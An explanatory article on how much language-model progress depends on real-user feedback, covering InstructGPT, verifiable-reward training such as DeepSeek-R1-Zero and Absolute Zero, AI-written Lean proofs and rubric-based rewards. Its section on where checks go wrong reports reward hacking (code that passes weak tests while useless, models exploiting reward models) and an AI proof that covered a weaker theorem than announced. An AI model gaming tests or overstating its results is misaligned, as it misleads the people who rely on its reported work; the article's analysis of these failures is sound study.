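# Which Parts of AI Progress Depend on Feedback from Real Users

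## How language models are trained and where users come in

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models first on a very large body of existing writing, then on smaller sets of examples and scores that turn them into assistants or coding tools. After release, users generate more information when they rate answers, ask again when an answer doesn't address their question, or keep some of the code and delete the rest. Developers collect much of this information. How much AI progress depends on it is less clear and varies by skill.

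How much AI progress depends on users matters to the dispute over how quickly AI could advance, including through a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software with no growth in the stock of chips. Users limit the speed of this process only where each improvement has to wait until people have tried the last one. AI systems can already do some of the research involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their success rate on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from a paper's code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

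### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the public internet. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists datasets that the company obtains from other businesses, data that users or crowd workers provide, and chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use. The list does not specify which training stage uses each source, so chats could enter at any stage. Pretraining does not require them, however, since the first language models had no users to learn from.

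The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training that developers call post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped. Both models had the fact, but post-training changed what the model did with it.

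Supervised fine-tuning is usually the next step. The developer assembles prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers token by token. People wrote those answers for the early systems, but existing models can now write some of them, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to predict how people would rate an answer. When a program can check the answer, as with a unit test or an answer key, the program supplies the score, which is called a verifiable reward. OpenAI combines many signals, which cover whether an answer is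 correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Only the last of these concerns users' reactions.

In Lambert's account, supervised fine-tuning teaches format and the basic ability to follow instructions. Preference training mostly teaches style, along with subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to write down, and brings a smaller gain in capability. RL with verifiable rewards raises performance in domains where a program can check the output. This division suggests that users might matter most for teaching style and taste, which programs are worst at grading. Lambert regards RLHF and related methods as core stages that developers cannot easily skip.

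### InstructGPT: customers' tasks, contractors' judgments

The "human feedback" used to train language models usually doesn't come from users. One example is InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF widely known among language-model developers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, a base model pretrained on internet text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers, choosing them with a screening test.

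The labellers first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model the team used about 33,000 prompts. A labeller saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and its training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

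$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *y_w* is the answer the labeller preferred, *y_l* is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the reward model predicts even odds. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, it predicts that a labeller would choose that answer about 73% of the time.

In the last step InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, and RL pushed it towards answers with a high value of

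$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability the model now gives its answer with the probability the fine-tuned model from the first step would give it. The second term therefore penalizes drift away from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The team's final version also mixed in some pretraining text to limit the loss of older skills.

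The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Users' only contribution was writing most of the prompts, including all of those used in the RL step. Labellers produced all the rankings. The users were customers who had typed requests into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and left out data from customers' finished applications.

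Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of that split. A labeller has to infer from the prompt alone what the customer wanted, and may infer wrongly. Any two labellers gave the same preference only about 73% of the time. The team also stopped asking labellers to mark answers as potentially harmful, because this took too much speculation about how somebody would use the answer, which the customer often knows but the labeller almost never does.

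Paid raters have since become more expert, but their judgments are still not user feedback. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers, working through the data company Snorkel AI, help improve Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. According to the news site dev.ua's summary of the investigation, two of the engineers said the pay was $280 for a task that takes about an hour and involves building prototypes and reviewing code. Many of these engineers could also be ordinary customers of Claude Code, but on these tasks they are labellers, because they are there to judge the tool and have no use of their own for the result.

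Real-user feedback is information from people using a product for their own purposes, such as ratings, edits, follow-up messages and continued use. Deployment data is broader and covers everything a developer can record once a system is in use, including the tasks people bring and the results of the work. For example, Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions classifies what kind of work people are doing, who they are and whether the work succeeds. A developer can learn all of this from a session without the user expressing any opinion. InstructGPT's prompts were also deployment data, but its customers gave no feedback on the answers that the labellers ranked.

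Employees are harder to classify. Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, and the whole company was using it within two months of his sharing it, according to O'Reilly. Staff who write their own software with the tool are real users by the definition above, although they are neither customers nor labellers. A developer can learn from them before releasing anything.

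### What users do for a developer

Users do at least six separate jobs, and an argument about "user data" can go wrong by sliding from one to another.

- They bring tasks. The customers who typed requests into OpenAI's Playground gave the InstructGPT team a sample of what people wanted from a language model.
- They score answers. When a user of Claude presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, as it explains in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).
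- They correct answers. Augment Code, which makes coding tools, designed a training method to capture signals from what developers do in the course of their normal work, where an edit to a suggested line can show what the line should have been.
- They reveal faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after release, when early use and user feedback helped to expose a flattering manner that its own tests had not caught.
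- They decide releases. Before a launch OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model, and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers set side by side, and their patterns of use.
- They pay. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), subscribers pay in advance for each period and the subscription renews until they cancel. Such income helps a company to buy the computing power for its next model.

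Instead of relying on users, a company can hire people to write tasks, as OpenAI did for the first InstructGPT models, and to rank and rewrite answers. Hiring people to find all the faults is harder, because some appear only when very many people use a system in ways that nobody at the company thought of. Users' payments provide no information about the model. They affect how much training a company can afford, though a company with rich investors can do without them for a time.

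### What Anthropic says it wants chats for

Companies seldom explain in public what they expect from user data. Anthropic had to give some explanation in August 2025, when it asked consumer users for permission to train on their conversations. Under the earlier rule in its *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic would not train on these conversations unless the user had given permission, for instance by sending feedback, or the company had flagged the conversation for a safety review. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage in AI model training*, calls this a change from opt-in to opt-out. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* points out that OpenAI and Google already trained on ChatGPT and Gemini chats by default.

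Anthropic's announcement *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says the data will help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It says the data will also improve safety by helping to detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake. In a passage quoted by meetpateltech in *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*, Anthropic gives the example of a developer debugging code with a model, which provides signals that help later models with similar tasks.

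This is useful evidence of what Anthropic hopes to gain from user data, but weak evidence of how much it gains, because the company was writing to people whose consent it wanted and did not say how large the benefit would be. It claimed only that the data would help, not that Claude could not improve at coding without it. Programs can often score a model's work in coding and much of reasoning, so Anthropic was asking for users' help partly in areas where it has other sources of feedback.

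Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users agree to their use in training, and for 30 days if they refuse. It says the longer period supports model development and safety work. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the first year after its launch, so a conversation with a 2025 model will probably reveal little about the faults of a 2029 model. The user's task may well remain useful, as may a correction that made the code run. Long retention therefore suits using chats as a store of problems and worked solutions better than it suits using each week's ratings to improve the next week's model.

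Under terms that took effect on October 8, 2025, Anthropic can train on what users type and what Claude produces unless users opt out in their settings. Even if they opt out, Anthropic can still use conversations on which they have sent feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers changes up to July 8, 2026, confirms that users still control whether their conversations are used for training. Incognito chats are excluded in any case. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that opting out later keeps both old and new chats out of future training, but does not remove chats from training runs already in progress or from models already trained on them.

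The consumer terms do not cover business accounts or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. By default, Anthropic can therefore use only the chats of individuals on free and personal plans. This excludes much professional work, which one might expect to be the most useful for training a coding model.

### Imagining the users away

We can judge what users contribute to a particular gain by considering what would happen without their feedback if the developer kept its computers, budget, paid labellers and grading programs and could use them differently. If the gain would disappear, it requires user feedback. If it would be smaller, slower or more expensive to achieve, user feedback helps but isn't required. If it would be unchanged, user feedback plays no part.

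The test has to hold the budget fixed. Otherwise every gain at a company funded by subscriptions would count as depending on users, because removing the users would also remove their money. We also have to specify which users we are removing. If we remove only the public, employees can still give feedback, and a gain that needs only their feedback does not have to wait for a release. The same test works for the tasks that users bring and for other deployment data, as long as we remove one thing at a time.

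Labellers produced all of InstructGPT's rankings, so users played no part in them. Labellers also had to write the prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because customers of the plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The process could therefore start without users' prompts, although labellers based some of theirs on the plans people had described when applying for access to the API.

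Training on OpenAI customers' prompts probably helped InstructGPT, but the experiment does not isolate how much. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public research tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this preference partly to a mismatch in tasks. Public datasets lean towards tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the FLAN and T0 models also learned from different answers and had no RL on labellers' preferences, and the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favoured InstructGPT because it had trained on similar prompts.

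Anthropic's change of terms is a less clear-cut case. Before the change, the company's rules kept most consumer chats out of training, yet it built several generations of Claude and a coding tool that its own engineers adopted within weeks. The skills Claude had by then cannot have depended on routine training on those chats. But Anthropic still had the feedback that people chose to send and the daily experience of its staff, and it could see which products customers kept paying for.

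## Skills a computer can grade

The first test of whether a skill depends on users is whether a program can check the work. If it can, a developer can score as many attempts as its computers can produce, without waiting for anyone to try the model. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts its answer, 77, in a box. A short program finds the box, compares the number with an answer key and returns a score of 1, so nobody has to read the working.

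Code needs a different kind of check, because many programs can solve the same problem. In another of Lambert's examples, the model has to write a function that returns any number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. A program runs the function for positions 0, 1 and 10, and the score is 1 if the results are 0, 1 and 55. Programmers call such checks unit tests, and some developers give partial credit for passing only some of them. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term "verifiable rewards" after first planning to call them "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a test can grade code without one true answer to compare it with.

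### From attempts to an update

Training with verifiable rewards follows the usual reinforcement learning cycle. The model writes several attempts at a stored problem, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt, and an algorithm then uses the scores to update the model.

A score means little by itself, since passing an easy problem is no great achievement. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore compares the attempts at each problem with one another. In its method, group relative policy optimization, an attempt with score *r_i* in a group of *G* attempts has the advantage

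$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 pass. The mean is 0.25. The passing attempts lie 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The algorithm pushes up the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts and pushes down the probability of the tokens in the other six, with three times as much force on each pass as on each failure.

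If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, no attempt would have been better than the rest and the model would have learned nothing, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time. The method also limits how much one update can change the probability of an attempt, and it penalises drift from an earlier version of the model, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

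People may have written the problem and its tests beforehand, but no one takes part in this loop, and the score is ready as soon as the program finishes running. Users would also be a poor substitute for the program, because a user normally sees one answer, or occasionally two side by side, while the formula requires a group of answers to the same problem from a recent version of the model. Lambert adds that this training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually goes over its examples once or twice.

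### Two experiments from 2025

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of how far this loop can go by itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, as described in *DeepSeek-R1*. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model saw no worked solutions in post-training. They instructed it to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the tags properly. They decided against using a reward model because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

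At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts. A person grading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years.

The team tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest whose answers are numbers. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers. Both of these later scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches without being given examples of this. None of this improvement depended on feedback from DeepSeek's users.

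DeepSeek still had to collect the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that step by having one model both set the tasks and solve them. Each task has a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would give a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs each proposed program twice, to get the true answer and to reject programs whose results vary. It then checks the model's solution by running code as well.

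The model earns a reward for setting a task as well as for solving one. If *s* is the share of its attempts at the task that succeed, the reward for setting it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for setting a task that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in 7 of 8. It gets nothing for impossible or trivial tasks. It therefore learns to set tasks that are hard but that it can sometimes solve. Correct solutions to these tasks also have large advantages. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

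Absolute Zero trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had already been trained on a lot of code, without using human-written problems or answers. The model's average score on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. The new model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, even though this training used only code. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model on these benchmarks, gained 3.2 points overall from the same method, less than the 4.5 points it gained from human-written problems. How much a model gained from the method depended heavily on what it had learned before.

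### Proofs that nobody had written before

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct. A program can check a proof written in Lean, a language in which the author spells out every step. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Writing proofs this way used to take experts a lot of time, but AI models can now do much of the writing.

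On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, both with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns two numbers computed from an *n* by *n* grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The permanent has almost the same formula, with plus signs where the determinant has minus signs. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(Ω(log^{4/3} *n*)) operations, and OpenAI's gives a bound of exp(Ω(log^{5/4} *n*)). Any fixed power *n^c* equals exp(*c* log *n*), and both exponents eventually outgrow *c* log *n* for any *c*, so no fixed power of *n* is enough.

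According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and produced the 73,000 lines of Lean code. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

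Some of this work took little effort once the model existed. In August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens used to find them at roughly $2,000. In October OpenAI released hundreds more, and most came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Other problems needed far more computing power. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, as The Next Web reported. That is about a century of work for a single agent, at a cost in the millions of dollars.

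These proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can do things users could not have taught them by rating answers, since no user knew how to prove VP ≠ VNP. They are weaker evidence about whether users contributed to the general ability behind the proofs, because the companies have published little about how they made the models. OpenAI said that the model behind an earlier result, its May 2026 disproof of a conjecture in geometry, was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Such a model may have had many kinds of post-training, and OpenAI uses some signals from users to train ChatGPT. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus objected at the time that outsiders did not know how the model was trained or how many prompts had failed.

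An OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In an interview with Scientific American, its developers described using reinforcement learning and increasing the time the model could think from minutes to hours. One of the researchers measured progress by grading the model's answers to the company's own test set himself, so OpenAI didn't need customers for that work.

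Users might also contribute ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. When they learned that OpenAI was working on something similar, Buckmaster asked whether its model had trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, according to Willison. The sessions contained their drafts. If the model had used them, the drafts would be deployment data rather than feedback, but they would still be a contribution from users, which a Lean certificate cannot rule out.

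The proofs of 2026 are better evidence than R1-Zero of how far AI has come in a field where programs can check the work. But R1-Zero is more useful for working out what causes progress, because its developers described their training method, which did not use users' ratings.

### What people still supply

R1-Zero's training needed no users but relied on a great deal of earlier human work. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including many pages of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this earlier training allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Presumably OpenAI's users had asked for those answers and posted them online, which would mean they made a small, indirect contribution.

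People also wrote most of the problems for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The collection included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, and 17,000 tasks from programming contests. In another 8,000 problems, the model had to fix bugs that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People probably found some of those bugs while using the software for their own purposes. The model learned from their experience with ordinary programs, although none of them had to use the model itself.

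Good tests can take more work to produce than the problems themselves. For the final DeepSeek-R1, the team gathered 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their tests secret. It had an older model write programs to generate candidate tests, then ran contestants' old submissions on them. It threw out any test that a correct submission failed. From the rest, it chose tests that incorrect submissions failed. The team therefore relied on thousands of correct and incorrect human submissions to select tests, even though a model had generated them.

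All of this material existed before the model. A developer can collect it without releasing anything, and Absolute Zero shows that models can do part of the work by setting their own tasks. The pretraining text is the hardest part to replace, and both experiments relied on it.

### New ability or better reliability

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

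$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A 2% chance of success on one attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 128 attempts, so the measure picks up abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

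For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve within 128 attempts falls from 92% to 50%. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model favour some of the solutions it could already produce and lose others. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

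Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, the model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning.

A later paper, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), disputes the conclusion and attributes the losses to too much training on problems the model can already solve. In its experiments, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the model's pass@256 score above that of the base model. This is good evidence that the narrowing is avoidable, but it doesn't quite prove that the ability was new, because a model that can solve a problem once in a thousand attempts still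 has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

Studies of what happens inside the models also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. They inserted mistakes into pieces of reasoning and tested whether they could detect them from the model's internal activity. They could do so about equally well at every stage, which they take as a sign that training had not changed the model's understanding. The model's accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its score over 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, although the findings of Yue and colleagues would suggest a fall. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end, and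 interprets them as new abilities. The two studies looked for different things, and a result from a very small model may not hold for a large one.

The view that training teaches a model new skills and the view that it only sharpens existing ones may be closer than they appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by practising simple steps until it can combine them. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, so it completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. The model can now do a task it almost always failed, even though training only made each step more reliable.

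This has a limit, because the advantage formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero when the whole group fails. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of a success in a group of 16, so it will rarely learn anything from that problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which surveys the dispute, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Training sharpens what the model can already do and may unlock new behaviour just beyond it. This fits Lambert's observation that such training became practical only with the stronger models available from about 2024.

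Neither answer gives users a larger role. If training only makes models more reliable, new abilities have to come from better pretraining or from a stronger model's solutions, and neither requires users' ratings. The proofs of 2026 also show that models can solve problems no person had solved, wherever their abilities come from.

### Where the check goes wrong

A program can reward a correct answer that was reached through bad reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions had between four and eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning, and the training update makes both more likely. Yue and colleagues read a trained model's correct answers to 25 hard GSM8K questions and found that, for two of the questions, none of those answers had valid reasoning.

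Models can also exploit a weak test by getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose, which is a form of reward hacking. In Lambert's Fibonacci example, a function that returns 0 for position 0, 1 for position 1 and 55 for everything else would pass all three tests and be useless. Developers can make this harder by hiding some of the tests. When Zhao and colleagues had their model write a program from examples, they showed it half of the examples and graded it on the others. But no set of tests covers every input, and users may be the first to try one the developer left out.

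An automatic check covers only what the developer chose to measure. Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model on tasks it set itself, using Python to check only whether its answers were right. The model occasionally produced alarming reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter. Lean confirms that every step follows, but not that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) explains. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, and Anthropic relied on AI models to compare its Lean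 proof with the printed version. Experts can check whether the theorems match by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Aaronson considers Lean certificates well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

Some checks are reliable but slow. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and their model, R1, improved only modestly on its predecessor in that area. The delay came from running the tests, so more users would not have shortened it.

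Work can be correct and still be unwanted. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it’s impossible to read it without AI help", in a message that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. In November, three researchers used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster method for a classic problem about networks. The model supplied the main ideas, and the researchers verified the argument, then made it simpler and clearer. Similarly, the people who maintain a program may reject code that passes all its tests.

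R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, because its reward didn't depend on whether people could read it. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly lowered the model's performance. It also had annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural style, and trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero's 77.9%. On ArenaHard, a benchmark meant to reflect which answers people prefer, R1 scored 92.3, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero. Some of the prompts came from users who had agreed to share them, but the preferences in the 66,000 pairs came from another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.

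## Skills a computer cannot grade: experts, rubrics and AI judges in place of users

DeepSeek used another model's preferences to train R1 because no program can determine which of two answers a person would rather read. The same problem arises with legal advice, medical explanations, essays and much office work. Users could help judge these, but a developer can also pay experts, have an AI model grade answers against a list of criteria, build a practice version of a workplace, or have another model play the user. A developer can start any of these before its product has customers.

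### Paying experts to demonstrate

The most direct method is to pay an expert to do the task, then train the model to imitate the result through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A step-by-step recording of a banker building a spreadsheet captures skills that finished spreadsheets don't show.

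Experts are expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, already 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that make large AI models, according to Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. These sums also pay for grading and for writing tasks.

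One of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed at AI laboratories and their suppliers said that demonstrations are most useful where experts can easily produce good examples but nobody can reliably grade attempts. A model can learn from a single good example through fine-tuning.

However, a model that imitates experts is unlikely to become better than they are. Forethought expects improvements in data quality to become harder once models pass that level. It still considers them possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Developers also have to check that contractors are doing the work themselves and not just using a language model, which a researcher told Barber and Denain was difficult.

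### Turning an expert's judgment into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge reads the model's answer and decides which criteria it meets, and the result becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric. If criterion *j* has weight *w_j*, and *c_j* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

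$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

The table applies the weights from the experiments to this rubric. Answer A works out the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B meets every criterion except the one about the dose, because it recommends 500 mEq.

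| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 (important) | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 (important) | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 (important) | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the severity of the acidosis | 0.3 (optional) | 0 | 1 |
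| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 (pitfall avoided) | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **out of 5.3** | **1.7/5.3 = 0.32** | **4.3/5.3 = 0.81** |

Answer B recommends more than three times the right dose and still scores 0.81. If B were in a group with 15 answers like A, its advantage under DeepSeek's formula would be +3.87, and training would make every part of the answer more likely, including the wrong dose. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, and got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give a single mark from 1 to 10.

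The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 16 answers to each prompt. In one, the model was trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. In this experiment, experts' answers were much more useful as a standard for grading than as examples to copy. Imitating them gave a score of 20.4%. Training on marks from an AI judge with no rubric gave 23.9%, and letting that judge compare each attempt with a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics that a model had written from the reference answers gave 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' own rubrics, at 34.8%.

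HealthBench uses rubrics and an AI judge, so the test closely resembled the training. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides a separate and more independent test. Training with science rubrics gave scores up to 7% higher on it, in relative terms, than training on marks a judge gave without rubrics. The gain is modest, but it can't come from learning to write answers that the judge marks highly, because the questions have correct answers.

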